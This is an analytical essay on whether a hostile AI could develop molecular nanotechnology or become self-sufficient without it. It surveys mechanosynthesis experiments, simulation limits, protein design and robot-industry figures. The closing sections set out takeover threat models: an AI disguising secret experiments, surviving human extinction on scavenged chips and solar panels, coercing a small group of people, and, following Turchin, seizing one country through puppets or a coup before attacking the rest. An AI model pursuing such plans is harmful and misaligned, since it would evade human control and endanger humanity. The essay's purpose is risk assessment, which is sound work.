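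The committee thought the evidence supported neither Drexler's confidence nor Smalley's. Drexler had said that positioning molecules mechanically would allow a million steps per second with the reliability of a computer's switches, and Smalley had said that the machines would never exist.

Freitas and Merkle had already guessed that the first assembler or nanofactory would arrive between 2015 and 2019, but those years passed without an assembler. They based the guess on the 45 years between the first hand-operated device that could copy itself, a set of blocks from 1957, and the first fully automatic one in 2002. They added the same 45 years to the early 1970s, when biologists put together a living amoeba from parts of other amoebas. They warned that money would affect the schedule more than technical difficulty would. There is also little reason to expect toy blocks and molecular machines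 to develop at the same pace.

### How inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscopy works

CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa that hopes to sell atomically precise manufacturing, has since carried out the kind of experiment the committee wanted. The Canadian government and the Canadian Bank Note Company pay for the work, and its papers list Freitas and Merkle among many co-authors.

The company uses a modified scanning tunnelling microscope. A standard one moves a sharp metal tip across a surface, less than a nanometre above it. A small voltage makes electrons cross the gap, and the resulting current changes so steeply with distance that the microscope can record the height of single atoms. Researchers have also used such tips to move atoms since 1990, but they seldom know exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged, which makes chemical reactions there hard to repeat.

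*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) solved this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. The end of the probe is the workpiece, and molecules on the surface below it are the tools. The probe is a silicon pyramid about 0.2 millimetres tall. Heating it to 1,200 °C gives it a clean top with flat terraces tens of nanometres across. The molecules are tall and spaced well apart. When the flat top passes over one of them, the molecule acts as the sharp tip and the microscope records an image of the probe.

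Each tool has a rigid body much like adamantane, with a germanium atom replacing one carbon atom. Three legs attach the tool to the surface. Two carbon atoms stick up from the germanium, and an iodine atom caps them to keep them from reacting too early.

To use a tool, the operator raises the voltage until the iodine comes off, leaving the carbon pair highly reactive. The operator then lines the tool up with a chosen spot on the probe, sets the voltage to zero, brings the two together and draws them apart. If a new image shows no change, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper. Once an image shows a change, the operator moves the probe over a fresh molecule, which provides a clean image of the result and can serve as the next tool.

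The first reaction that Barrera and colleagues reported removed one chosen hydrogen atom from a silicon surface, and it worked in 27 of 28 trials at 4.4 K. They calculated that moving the atom from the silicon to the tool would lower its energy by about 2 electronvolts (a unit of energy suited to single atoms), but that a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts prevents this when the tool is at a distance. The barrier shrinks and finally disappears as the tool approaches, so pushing the tool closer is enough to move the atom across, even in extreme cold.

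This experiment is a clear counterexample to the broadest version of Smalley's final argument. The tool moves along a single line and nothing controls the surrounding atoms individually, yet the intended reaction nearly always happens. The experiment also improves on the one Jones cited because no current flows during the reaction, although the operator must still apply a voltage beforehand to remove the iodine.

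### Adding carbon and removing silicon

Building a structure requires a tool that adds atoms as well as one that removes hydrogen. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) added carbon atoms in pairs. They first removed two hydrogen atoms on either side of a shallow trough in the silicon surface, which left two reactive spots. They then brought up a tool carrying a carbon pair, which bonded to the silicon, broke away from the germanium and settled across the trough. By repeating this with fresh tools, they placed nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms, in an X shape.

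Cowie and colleagues also added a second pair of carbon atoms to one already in place, making a four-atom chain that nobody had reported before. The pairs and chains stayed intact for days at 4 K. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used a different tool to pull individual silicon atoms out of the surface, and removed about ten in a row to cut an L-shaped pattern.

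| Operation | Temperature | Successes | Rate, with 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 4.4 K | 27 of 28 | 96% (82–99%) | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place a carbon pair | 4 K | 184 of 197 | 93% (89–96%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 | 97% (91–99%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 4 K | 45 of 49 | 92% (81–97%) | Cowie and colleagues |
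| Extend the other pair too | 4 K | 27 of 32 | 84% (68–93%) | Cowie and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | 4 K | 63 of 63 | 100% (94–100%) | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom | 77 K | 100 of 100 | 100% (96–100%) | Blue and colleagues |

These experiments also show the sticky fingers problem in practice. When the first tool pulls away, either the carbon-germanium bond or the carbon-silicon bond could break. Cowie and colleagues calculate that breaking them takes 5.20 and 5.14 electronvolts respectively, so close that the figures barely help predict which will break. On bare silicon, Blue and colleagues found that the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many of the others, it kept the carbon and tore out a silicon atom. On the hydrogen-covered surface with two prepared spots, the carbon stayed 93 percent of the time.

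Blue and colleagues then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which raised the energy of the bond to 5.49 electronvolts. The new tool removed silicon every time and never left its carbon behind. Smalley was right that a tool may not let go, but chemists can largely control whether it does by changing the tool or preparing the surface. It is still unknown how many other reactions they can control this well, which is the question Smalley raised in his last letter.

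All the figures come from one company, CBN. Everyone who wrote the silicon paper works or has worked there, and the company has applied for patents. It treats the underlying data as proprietary, although it will consider academic requests. If an independent laboratory repeated the results, that would add a great deal of confidence. The researchers also cannot observe the bonds directly, so they infer what they have made from microscope images, calculations and changes in the tool. A removal of silicon can count as a success even if the reaction knocks a second silicon atom loose and leaves it on the surface, as sometimes happened, though the researchers could then pick up the stray atom with another tool.

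The low temperatures matter too. Cold reduces wobble, so at 4 K an arm strays only about a ninth as far as at room temperature. It also prevents unwanted reactions. Chemists estimate how often a reaction with an energy barrier $E$ will happen, at absolute temperature $T$, as roughly

$$10^{13}\, e^{-E/k_B T}\ \text{times per second}$$

where $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that some unwanted reaction has a barrier of half an electronvolt. At room temperature it would happen about 35,000 times a second, but at 77 K it would happen less than once in a trillion years. A process that never fails at 77 K may therefore fail constantly in a warm room. A factory could keep its working parts cold, but a machine that copied itself in the open air, as Yudkowsky's diamondoid bacteria would, could not easily do so.

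### From 18 atoms to a machine

A cubic micrometre of diamond, roughly the volume of a bacterium, contains about $1.76 \times 10^{11}$ atoms. Suppose that a microscope like CBN's could place one carbon pair every minute. This is probably generous, because the operator takes a new image after every approach. Building the cube would take

$$\frac{1.76 \times 10^{11}}{2} = 8.8 \times 10^{10}\ \text{minutes}$$

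or about 167,000 years.

The main obstacle would be time, not the supply of tools. Each tool places one pair of atoms, so the cube would use up 88 billion tools. If each needed a square 100 nanometres on a side to keep its image separate from the others, they would all fit on about nine square centimetres of silicon. A million microscopes working on separate blocks could place the same number of atoms in two months, but something else would have to join the blocks together.

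Errors would spoil the cube long before anyone finished it. If each step succeeds 93 percent of the time, the chance of completing nine steps without a mistake is $0.93^9$, or about 52 percent. For 100 steps it is

$$0.93^{100} \approx 0.0007$$

or 0.07 percent, and a cube needs 88 billion.

Error correction can change this calculation. If the operator could notice and undo every failure, 100 successful placements would take only about 108 attempts. The errors that matter are those that go unnoticed or cause lasting damage. In 9 of the 351 attempts that Cowie and colleagues counted, the tool took a neighbouring hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. This creates a reactive gap that the operator has to repair before continuing. Blue and colleagues took a first step towards such repairs by picking up stray silicon atoms.

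The smallest assembler in *Nanosystems* can tolerate only about one uncorrected error in 100 million operations. The 163 silicon removals without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of almost 2 percent. To show with 95 percent confidence that a process fails less than once in 100 million times, researchers would need about 300 million successes in a row, which would take 570 years at one a minute. The process would have to become much faster before they could measure the necessary accuracy.

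A single machine built to Drexler's designs would place a million atoms per second, about 30 million times as fast as a carbon pair a minute. It could finish the cube in two days, but a kilogram of diamond contains $5 \times 10^{25}$ atoms and would take it 1.6 trillion years. Smalley calculated in 2001 that even at a billion atoms a second, a single assembler would need millions of years to make a useful amount of anything.

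Self-copying is the way around this limit. Suppose that the cubic micrometre of diamond is itself a machine that can make another like it. It weighs about $3.5 \times 10^{-15}$ kilograms, so the number of doublings needed to reach a kilogram is

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{3.5 \times 10^{-15}} \approx 48$$

At two days per copy, that takes about 14 weeks instead of 1.6 trillion years. Ten more doublings would turn the kilogram into a ton in less than three more weeks. Speed still matters, because at one carbon pair a minute the first copy alone would take 167,000 years. But even at Drexler's speed, a machine that couldn't copy itself would produce nothing large enough to see.

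To copy itself, a machine would have to build its own arms, tools and frame and fit them together. CBN's apparatus makes none of its own parts. Chemists prepare the tool molecules in flasks, and engineers etch the probes from silicon wafers. The carbon patterns it builds have no moving parts and cannot position another atom.

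## Whether an AI could develop molecular nanotechnology quickly

Even if molecular nanotechnology is possible, an AI might need decades to develop it. Human researchers have got as far as placing 18 carbon atoms on a silicon surface. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI able to design proteins could develop the full technology in about a week. To work that quickly, it would have to replace nearly all the remaining experiments with thought, or run them far faster than people can.

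### The attempt to build with diamond

In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal examined how far human researchers had got with molecular nanotechnology. titotal simulates nanoscale materials professionally but is not an expert on mechanosynthesis, so consulted Philip Moriarty, who had tried it in the laboratory.

The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Freitas and Merkle, began in the early 2000s with a four-stage plan: demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, build complicated structures with it, run many tools in parallel, and make a nanofactory. Its members expected to finish the first three stages by 2023 and to have nanofactories on the market by 2030. Nearly all of them worked on theory, and titotal found only theoretical and computational work in their list of publications.

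Moriarty's group at Nottingham was the only experimental team. He joined after a 2004 debate in which he called even the most basic proposed reaction "practically near-impossible". The work began in 2008, and after ten months of working with diamond, his group had only a few blurred images of the surface.

Moriarty told titotal that much of the trouble came from the tip of the microscope. A tip that loses its atomic sharpness over silicon is fairly easy to repair with a voltage pulse or a gentle push into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so the operator has to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also much harder to prepare than silicon ones. The group switched to silicon, where it used the tip to operate a tiny mechanical switch. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s.

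titotal concluded that years of calculations about the best tool for diamond had been useless in practice, since nobody could see the surface well enough to tell whether a tool had worked. The people doing the calculations had not foreseen this problem. titotal also described the research as "fairly dead", which turned out to be wrong, because CBN has since placed carbon on silicon reliably. CBN got around the trouble with tips by having the tip and the surface swap roles. That was a clever idea, and an AI might have had it in 2008, but somebody would still have had to make the tools and try them.

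At the 2023 rate of research, titotal guessed that molecular nanotechnology was at least 60 years away, if it ever came. Moriarty said that nobody had used a microscope to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure in the 33 years since researchers first arranged single atoms with one. Both were judging human progress in a small, poorly funded field, so neither figure applies directly to a superintelligence.

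### The cost of simulating chemistry

An AI could skip much of the laboratory work if it could calculate what each tool would do. Physicists know the equations that govern electrons, but every electron affects every other, so accurate solutions quickly become expensive. If the cost of a method grows as the $p$th power of the system's size $n$, doubling the size multiplies the cost by

$$\frac{(2n)^p}{n^p} = 2^p$$

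If a method's computing time grows with the seventh power of the system's size, doubling the size multiplies the time by 128. Faster methods have computing times that grow more slowly because they leave things out. Density functional theory uses the overall density of the electrons instead of tracking each one. Molecular mechanics does not model electrons and treats atoms roughly as balls joined by springs.

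| Method | Power $p$ | Cost of doubling the size | Cost of ten times the size | Gain in size from a million times more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly accurate quantum chemistry | 7 | 128 times | 10 million times | 7 times |
| Density functional theory | 3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Molecular mechanics | 2 | 4 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

A calculation that takes a day with the most accurate of these methods would take about 27,000 years for a system ten times as large. Buying more computers therefore does little to increase the size of the systems that can be simulated accurately.

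The methods that need less computation are often not accurate enough. The rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier, so an error of $\Delta E$ in the barrier multiplies the predicted rate by $e^{\Delta E / k_B T}$. At room temperature, an error of 0.1 electronvolts makes the rate wrong by a factor of about 50, and an error of 0.2 electronvolts by a factor of more than 2,000. Errors of this size are common in density functional theory.

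titotal gives an example from the Nanofactory Collaboration's own papers. Researchers simulated a tool that places a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The pair bonded to the diamond easily, but when the tool withdrew, taking the pair with it needed about 1 electronvolt less energy than leaving it behind. A tool with germanium atoms failed to leave the pair in four simulated attempts out of five, and one with silicon atoms failed every time. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and reported that the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal found that suspicious, but an experiment is the only way to be sure which simulation was right.

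The head of a molecular nanotechnology company replied to titotal with an even more pessimistic view of simulation. In their experience, calculations take days or weeks and seldom match laboratory results. Reliable predictions would need methods whose computing time grows with the seventh power of the system's size, which the company head thought nobody could use on anything larger than helium. That is an exaggeration, since chemists routinely use such methods on small molecules, but a tool, its load and the surface around them contain many more atoms. Simulations of moving atoms must also advance in steps of about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so following one millisecond takes a trillion steps.

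The company head expects AI to be very useful for designing larger, stiff parts, because molecular mechanics is good enough when no bonds form or break. The difficulty is with the reactions that would make the parts.

### Whether the machines could work first time

Another critic, who considers AI alignment extremely important, takes no position on whether self-copying nanomachines are possible but argues that nobody could build them in a single attempt. In the critic's view, even the most intelligent AI would need data about a new kind of machine to learn how it behaves. To get that data, it would need good laboratories to run specific experiments, build prototypes and report in detail how they failed.

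Engineers sometimes build complicated things that work the first time. An experienced engineer can design a new circuit board, order the chips and expect the board to run. The critic answers that this works because other people have already tested every chip thoroughly, and that no comparable stock of nanomachine parts exists.

The AI might instead start from living cells, which already copy themselves. To direct them, it would have to make them exchange messages and run software, or at least connect to the internet. The critic thinks this would also take a lot of research. The AI could keep some experiments secret by disguising them as other work, but experiments unrelated to nanomachines would teach it little about them.

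If the critic is right, people who wanted to delay nanotechnology could probably do so for years, and could study very capable AI systems in the meantime. The critic concedes that automated factories, humanoid robots or further human research on nanomachines could weaken the argument.

The weakest part of the argument is its claim about simulation, because a designer does not need to simulate a whole machine from the laws of physics. Chipmakers simulate in detail how current flows through one transistor, then design circuits with simple rules that summarise its behaviour. An AI could likewise limit its most detailed calculations to a few building blocks. It could also choose blocks that are unusually easy to predict, and leave wide margins for error wherever it was unsure. This would not help if the easy blocks were unsuitable for building an assembler.

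One person who argued with the company head imagined 10,000 of the smartest scientists and engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and practically no new experiments, and gave them a 40 percent chance of designing the technology. The company head gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers somebody is holding up behind their back, which a billion years of thought wouldn't help with. The comparison is unfair, because the scientists could learn a great deal about chemistry from existing measurements, while the person guessing has no evidence to work from. But the company head also pointed out that many published results are wrong, and an AI that could not repeat the experiments might not know which results to discard.

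### AlphaFold and designed proteins

Yudkowsky replied to the one-shot argument by saying that people had made the same claim about proteins. He recalls being told in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not work out a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, because the number of possible shapes is astronomical. He thought this was the hardest step in his scenario, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for specially chosen proteins. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a Google DeepMind system that was far from a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories could measure them.

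AlphaFold's success seriously undermines the argument that an AI cannot find an answer because the calculation is difficult. It learned patterns from proteins whose shapes people had already measured, rather than following every atom as a protein folded. But as Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* notes, its strength came from specialised data that took decades to collect. No such collection exists for mechanosynthesis. AlphaFold is therefore good evidence that AI can replace future experiments when there are enough past ones to learn from.

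Designing proteins is closer to what Yudkowsky's AI has to do, and it now works much of the time. In August 2026 Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* described a test in which two of the company's models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, designed proteins for 15 targets with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20 percent of the designs bound to their target, though the rate ranged from 90 percent for some targets to zero for others. Fierce Biotech's *Nobel Laureate Jennifer Doudna enters AI protein design arena* reports that Doudna's team succeeded at a harder task, using AI to design a new enzyme that binds to DNA and cuts it.

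Suppose that a first crude machine needs ten new proteins, and that each design works 20 percent of the time. The chance that all ten work at the first attempt is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or one in ten million. If the AI instead orders 20 versions of each and tests them separately, the chance of at least one good version of every part is

$$(1 - 0.8^{20})^{10} \approx 0.89$$

A single round of 200 tests makes an otherwise hopeless plan likely to succeed. This supports the critic's claim that experiments are necessary, but it also shows that an AI might need few rounds if it can run many tests at once. The calculation is generous because it assumes that the versions fail independently. For a target where every design fails, testing more versions of the same approach may not help. A protein that binds a target is also much simpler than one that works as part of a programmable machine.

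Progress with proteins makes the first step of Yudkowsky's scenario more plausible than it was in 2008, but it matters less for the later steps, in which protein machines build tougher machines. titotal doubts that a wobbling biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does, and asks how such a machine would stop two tools from sticking together.

AI is also making quantum chemistry faster. Open Molecules 2025, a collection that Meta and its partners released in May 2025, contains more than 100 million density functional theory calculations. A model trained on them can estimate energies far more quickly than the original method, but it also learns that method's errors. Its developers could add more accurate calculations for small molecules and hope that what the model learns from them also applies to larger ones, as it sometimes does. The company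 head was impressed by a model trained only on crystals that also worked well for liquids and gases. But nobody can tell how well such a model predicts mechanosynthesis until somebody makes measurements to compare it with.

### The disputed enzyme discovery

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* that its AI agents had made a biological discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The company had asked them to look for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 agents worked in parallel for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked about 3,500 for closer study and narrowed those to 20.

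*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a paper by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues that has not been peer reviewed, reports that one AI agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual reverse transcriptase. Each repeated unit is about 200 DNA letters long. The system occurs in very large viruses that infect bacteria. The pattern resembles the repeats in CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes, but nobody knows what the new system does.

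Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently completed a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says that his unpublished work describes essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Mestre said he could not show that Anthropic had taken the work deliberately. He said that information about it might have reached the model in training, but he thought it more likely that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's account suggested. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

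Anthropic says an experienced scientist could need weeks or months for this kind of search. If that means two weeks to three months, the agents were roughly 16 to 100 times faster. This speedup applies only to searching data that other people had already collected. Human scientists did all of the laboratory work and still have to find out what the system is for. If Mestre is right about the human direction, even the search is weaker evidence of what AI can do alone.

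Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that biology will eventually need robots that can do the fiddly, one-off tasks a good student does almost by instinct, and that such robots are not close. Anthropic is investing in equipment that would let its agents operate laboratory devices safely. A superintelligence might design better robots, but someone would still have to build them.

### A million superintelligences

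titotal expects laboratory work to remain the bottleneck even for a very advanced AI. A program learning the board game Go can play 100,000 games a minute, whereas people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI that relies on human technicians has to work at their pace. If it wants to replace them, it first needs an automated laboratory, which people would have to build, and titotal thinks this would probably take more than a few years.

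A commenter objected that titotal had mostly examined what ordinary human research could achieve, and asked whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. The commenter guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance of some very powerful nanofactory, but only a 5 percent chance that it would be diamondoid, and thought some other material would probably be good enough and much easier to work with. In the commenter's scenario, the AIs command an obedient nation of people, who build an automated laboratory in a year or two and carry out the AIs' instructions until it is ready.

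titotal still thought the AIs would fail, and doubted the premise as well. A million superintelligences might have different aims and betray one another, and somebody in the obedient nation might warn the rest of the world. If the AIs could control people so completely that nobody would, titotal asked, why would they need nanotechnology? The commenter had not claimed that the project would be secret, and agreed that secrecy would make it much harder. But Yudkowsky's scenario does require secrecy, so the commenter's 50 percent is too high for that scenario even on the commenter's own reasoning.

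Much of this disagreement comes down to how many experiments have to follow one another. If the work takes $N$ rounds, each with thinking time $a$ and laboratory time $b$, the total time is

$$T = N(a + b)$$

Suppose, using invented figures, that people would need 500 rounds of experiments, each with two weeks of thinking and two weeks in the laboratory. The project would take them about 38 years. An AI that thought instantly would still need about 19 years, because it would save only the thinking time. If it also chose better experiments and needed only 50 rounds, it would finish in just under two years. An automated laboratory that completed each round in a day would reduce this to 50 days.

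Running experiments in parallel reduces the number of rounds, $N$, because the AI can test many possibilities in each one, but it doesn't help when the AI needs one result before it knows what to try next. If each round takes a day, Yudkowsky's week allows only seven, so he has to believe that the AI could work out nearly everything by thinking. Someone who expects the work to take a few years can accept most of what titotal says about laboratories.

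In 2008, Freitas and Merkle replied to Richard Jones in *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, describing several of the problems he had raised as "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". That is compatible with either view of how quickly an AI could develop the technology, because a soluble problem may take few experiments or many.

### Snodin's estimate

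In 2022, the researcher Ben Snodin guessed there was a 1 to 2 percent chance that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2040 without transformative AI arriving first. He had a relevant doctorate and had spent the equivalent of about nine months of full-time work on the subject. By transformative AI he meant AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. His "advanced nanotechnology" includes Drexler's factories and anything else that uses nanoscale machinery to make a similar range of products as cheaply and quickly.

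Critics of Yudkowsky's scenario might be tempted to quote this figure, but it leaves out the case they are arguing about. Snodin made a separate guess for that case. He gave transformative AI a 16 percent chance of arriving by 2040, and advanced nanotechnology a 50 percent chance of being possible at all. If both held, he thought there was a 40 percent chance that the technology would follow by 2040. Multiplying these gives

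$$0.16 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 \approx 0.03$$

or 3 percent. Most of the reason this number is small is that Snodin did not expect transformative AI so soon. Given that such AI does arrive by 2040, his figures imply a $0.5 \times 0.4$, or 20 percent, chance of advanced nanotechnology by the same date. Somebody who gave transformative AI a 60 percent chance and kept his other guesses would get 12 percent instead of 3.

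Snodin's 20 percent does not settle the question either. Transformative AI need not be superintelligent, so the figure might be too low for Yudkowsky's AI. On the other hand, it covers all the time left before 2040, which could be more than a decade, and it includes publicly known projects. Snodin expected many years of obvious warning signs before the technology arrived, although he thought transformative AI might change this. He described his numbers as very made up and liable to change.

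## Whether an AI could kill or outlast humanity without nanotechnology

Extinction is the AI catastrophe most likely to depend on molecular nanotechnology, at least if the AI must survive it. Self-copying molecular factories could make an AI self-sufficient in one step. Without them, it would need an industry of ordinary machines that could keep its chips and power supply running after people were dead.

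### What an AI would need to survive without people

Under Ajeya Cotra's proposed test, a population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human suddenly died. At first, its robots would only have to maintain the power supply and the data centres. The AIs could fit more copies onto the same chips by improving their software, but those gains would run out. They would then have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Eventually they would have to cope with scarce materials, their own pollution and geomagnetic storms.

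Passing the test depends on both the AI's abilities and the machines already in place. An AI capable of running a power station might still fail if people had never given it the robots to do so. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing all the people from any major industry today would reduce its output to zero. Tractors, for example, make farmers far more productive but would stand idle without farmers.

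In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree about how soon AI could do without human workers. Lee is a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots. Cotra guesses that today's AIs need the work of tens of millions of people, though nobody has counted. Lee adds that much of what those people know is not written down. For example, thousands of specialists know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

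A population of robots can keep going only if each robot does enough work in its lifetime to replace itself. Let $L$ be a robot's working life and $T$ the robot labour needed to make another, including its share of the mining, chipmaking and power supply. Each robot can then make

$$R = \frac{L}{T}$$

replacements, and the population shrinks if $R$ is less than 1. Suppose, using an invented figure, that making a robot takes six months of robot labour. Robots that last five years could each make ten more. Robots that wore out beyond repair after a week could each make only a twenty-sixth of one, however clever the AI that controlled them. Lee worries about durability for this reason, though he is thinking of profits. A human body can work for decades, whereas a robot may need a new elbow motor after a few days.

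Nanotechnology would make $T$ extremely small. Even if one of Drexler's desktop factories broke down after a month, it could make hundreds of copies of itself first.

There may be an intermediate technology between molecular nanotechnology and ordinary robots. Cotra thinks a superintelligence might direct laboratory research leading to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves, possibly before humanoid robots are good enough. A reader commenting on *The Industrial Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought on how fast industry could grow, suggests engineered animals. Fruit flies can double their total mass every one to three days, and metamorphosis rearranges a body into a new form. At one doubling every two days, a gram of such creatures would become a ton in 40 days. However, they would need an enormous amount of food, and nobody knows how to engineer an insect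 that metamorphoses into something able to do factory work.

### Whether an AI could live off what people left behind

Some people think an AI could kill everyone first and become self-sufficient afterwards. In one version of this argument, everyone has died, and a single AI as intelligent as the mathematician John von Neumann runs on one chip, with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. It searches houses and data centres for more chips and panels, and uses each new set to run another copy of itself. The robots build more robots from scrap. Solar panels last about 30 years and graphics chips reportedly last for decades, so the AI has decades to learn how to make new ones.

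An AI could also manage with a much simpler chip industry than ours. Human chipmakers use very complicated machines because they must make chips cheaply and in large numbers. Electron beams can draw finer patterns with simpler equipment, but they are very slow. An AI that didn't have to sell its chips could make up for this by running many of these machines at once.

An opponent of this argument at first replied that the electricity grid would collapse within days and that robots would soon fail without spare parts from a working economy. He thought an AI that had not automated the economy first might need at least 300 to 3,000 years to rebuild it. He then realized he had overlooked solar panels, which don't need a grid, and accepted that such an AI could rebuild supply chains "painfully and slowly" and would therefore be an existential threat if hostile.

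The two still disagreed about how much computing power the AI would need. A data-centre chip can draw about 700 watts, whereas a 400-watt solar panel averages perhaps 67 watts over a year because of nights and clouds. Running one chip continuously would therefore take about ten panels, plus batteries. This is manageable if a copy of the AI fits on one chip. If a copy needs a thousand chips, two robots would have to connect and maintain 10,000 panels before they could run a second copy.

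The thought experiment also assumes that nobody survives. Even a few thousand angry survivors could seriously threaten a small colony of robots surrounded by solar panels, because it would be easy to find and smash. The argument still shows that an AI could manage without a complete modern economy on the day people died, as long as it had enough chips, robots and electricity to last until it could make more.

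### How quickly robots could replace people

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and probably will within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will never happen.

The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counted a record 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the number would double in eight years. Most of these robots do a narrow range of jobs in places that people have arranged for them, so they are of limited use for repairing a power line or clearing a blocked mine.

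Humanoid robots could use tools and buildings designed for people, but there are far fewer of them. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three conflicting counts for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 shipped worldwide, while Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone shipped more than 30,000.

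Few of these robots do useful work. The Federation found only about 7,000 humanoids sold in 2025 in its stricter count, which leaves out consumer and military robots. According to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, many went to research institutions or to companies that wanted data for training AI. Carmakers were testing a handful or at most a few dozen in each plant.

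The number of humanoid robots could still grow quickly. Bank of America forecasts shipments of 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If the second figure is also for a single year, shipments would have to rise by about 91 percent a year. If that rate continued after 2030, the total shipped would pass 30 million in 2034 and 60 million in 2035. That would be enough robots to fit Cotra's forecast, if none wore out and each could replace a person. But Bank of America's forecast for 2026 is already demanding. If Counterpoint's figure is right, manufacturers would have to ship about 68,000 humanoids in the second half of the year to meet it, three times as many as in the first.

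Companies would have a strong reason to buy capable robots. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* considers a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of labour costing $30 an hour. The robot would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. This calculation leaves out electricity and repairs, and it assumes the robot does the job as well and as fast as a person. Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500. If capable robots also built robots and factories, the result could be self-reinforcing growth, known as an industrial explosion.

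Lee doubts that robots will soon do so. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up something fragile without crushing it, which is much harder for robots than dancing. Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their software rather than their hardware. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots far more useful almost immediately, though it would help much less if Lee is right.

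He also expects companies to automate most of a job and hire a person for the rest. A simple machine fixed to the floor is usually cheaper than a humanoid robot, even if somebody has to carry parts to it. This makes business sense but does not make AIs self-sufficient. If AIs now depend on 30 million workers, automating 99 percent of the work would still leave them dependent on 300,000 people, some at remote mines and others in chip factories.

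An AI could become dangerous while it still needed some human workers. Cotra notes that once only hundreds or thousands of people were necessary, an AI might manage with a small group that it had coerced or that had willingly joined it. Lee thinks a society run this way would need far more people, because the jobs are spread all over the world.

Chips may be a worse bottleneck than robots. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, using lithography machines from the Netherlands and materials from many other countries. Cotra says AI companies' orders are already straining TSMC's capacity. That strain gives the industry a reason to automate, but because the supply chain is spread across so many countries, an AI that controlled every robot in China or every data centre in America would still depend on factories elsewhere.

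### Turchin's plan to take one country first

In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Turchin describes how an AI might solve this problem without molecular nanotechnology or great superintelligence. The AI would take over one country, build a robotic economy there, and then attack everyone else.

An AI might take over a country by advising a politician who wins an election, by running the government's computer systems or by arranging a military coup. Turchin doubts that anyone would simply put an AI in charge of nuclear weapons, because the people who look after them are very cautious. But an AI that controlled the government would control the weapons too. He expects it to rule secretly through human puppets, since no other country would accept an openly AI-run state. He limits the takeover to one country because different political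 systems need different methods, which would be hard to carry out everywhere at once.

Seizing a country needs no new technology, and people have done it in many ways. But few countries would be worth seizing. The International Federation of Robotics' *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026) reports about 2 million robots in Chinese factories, roughly two-fifths of the world's total. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports an even larger Chinese share of humanoid shipments. China also has nuclear weapons, but it does not make the best AI chips. Taiwan makes them, but it has no nuclear weapons, and its economy is too small to supply everything else.

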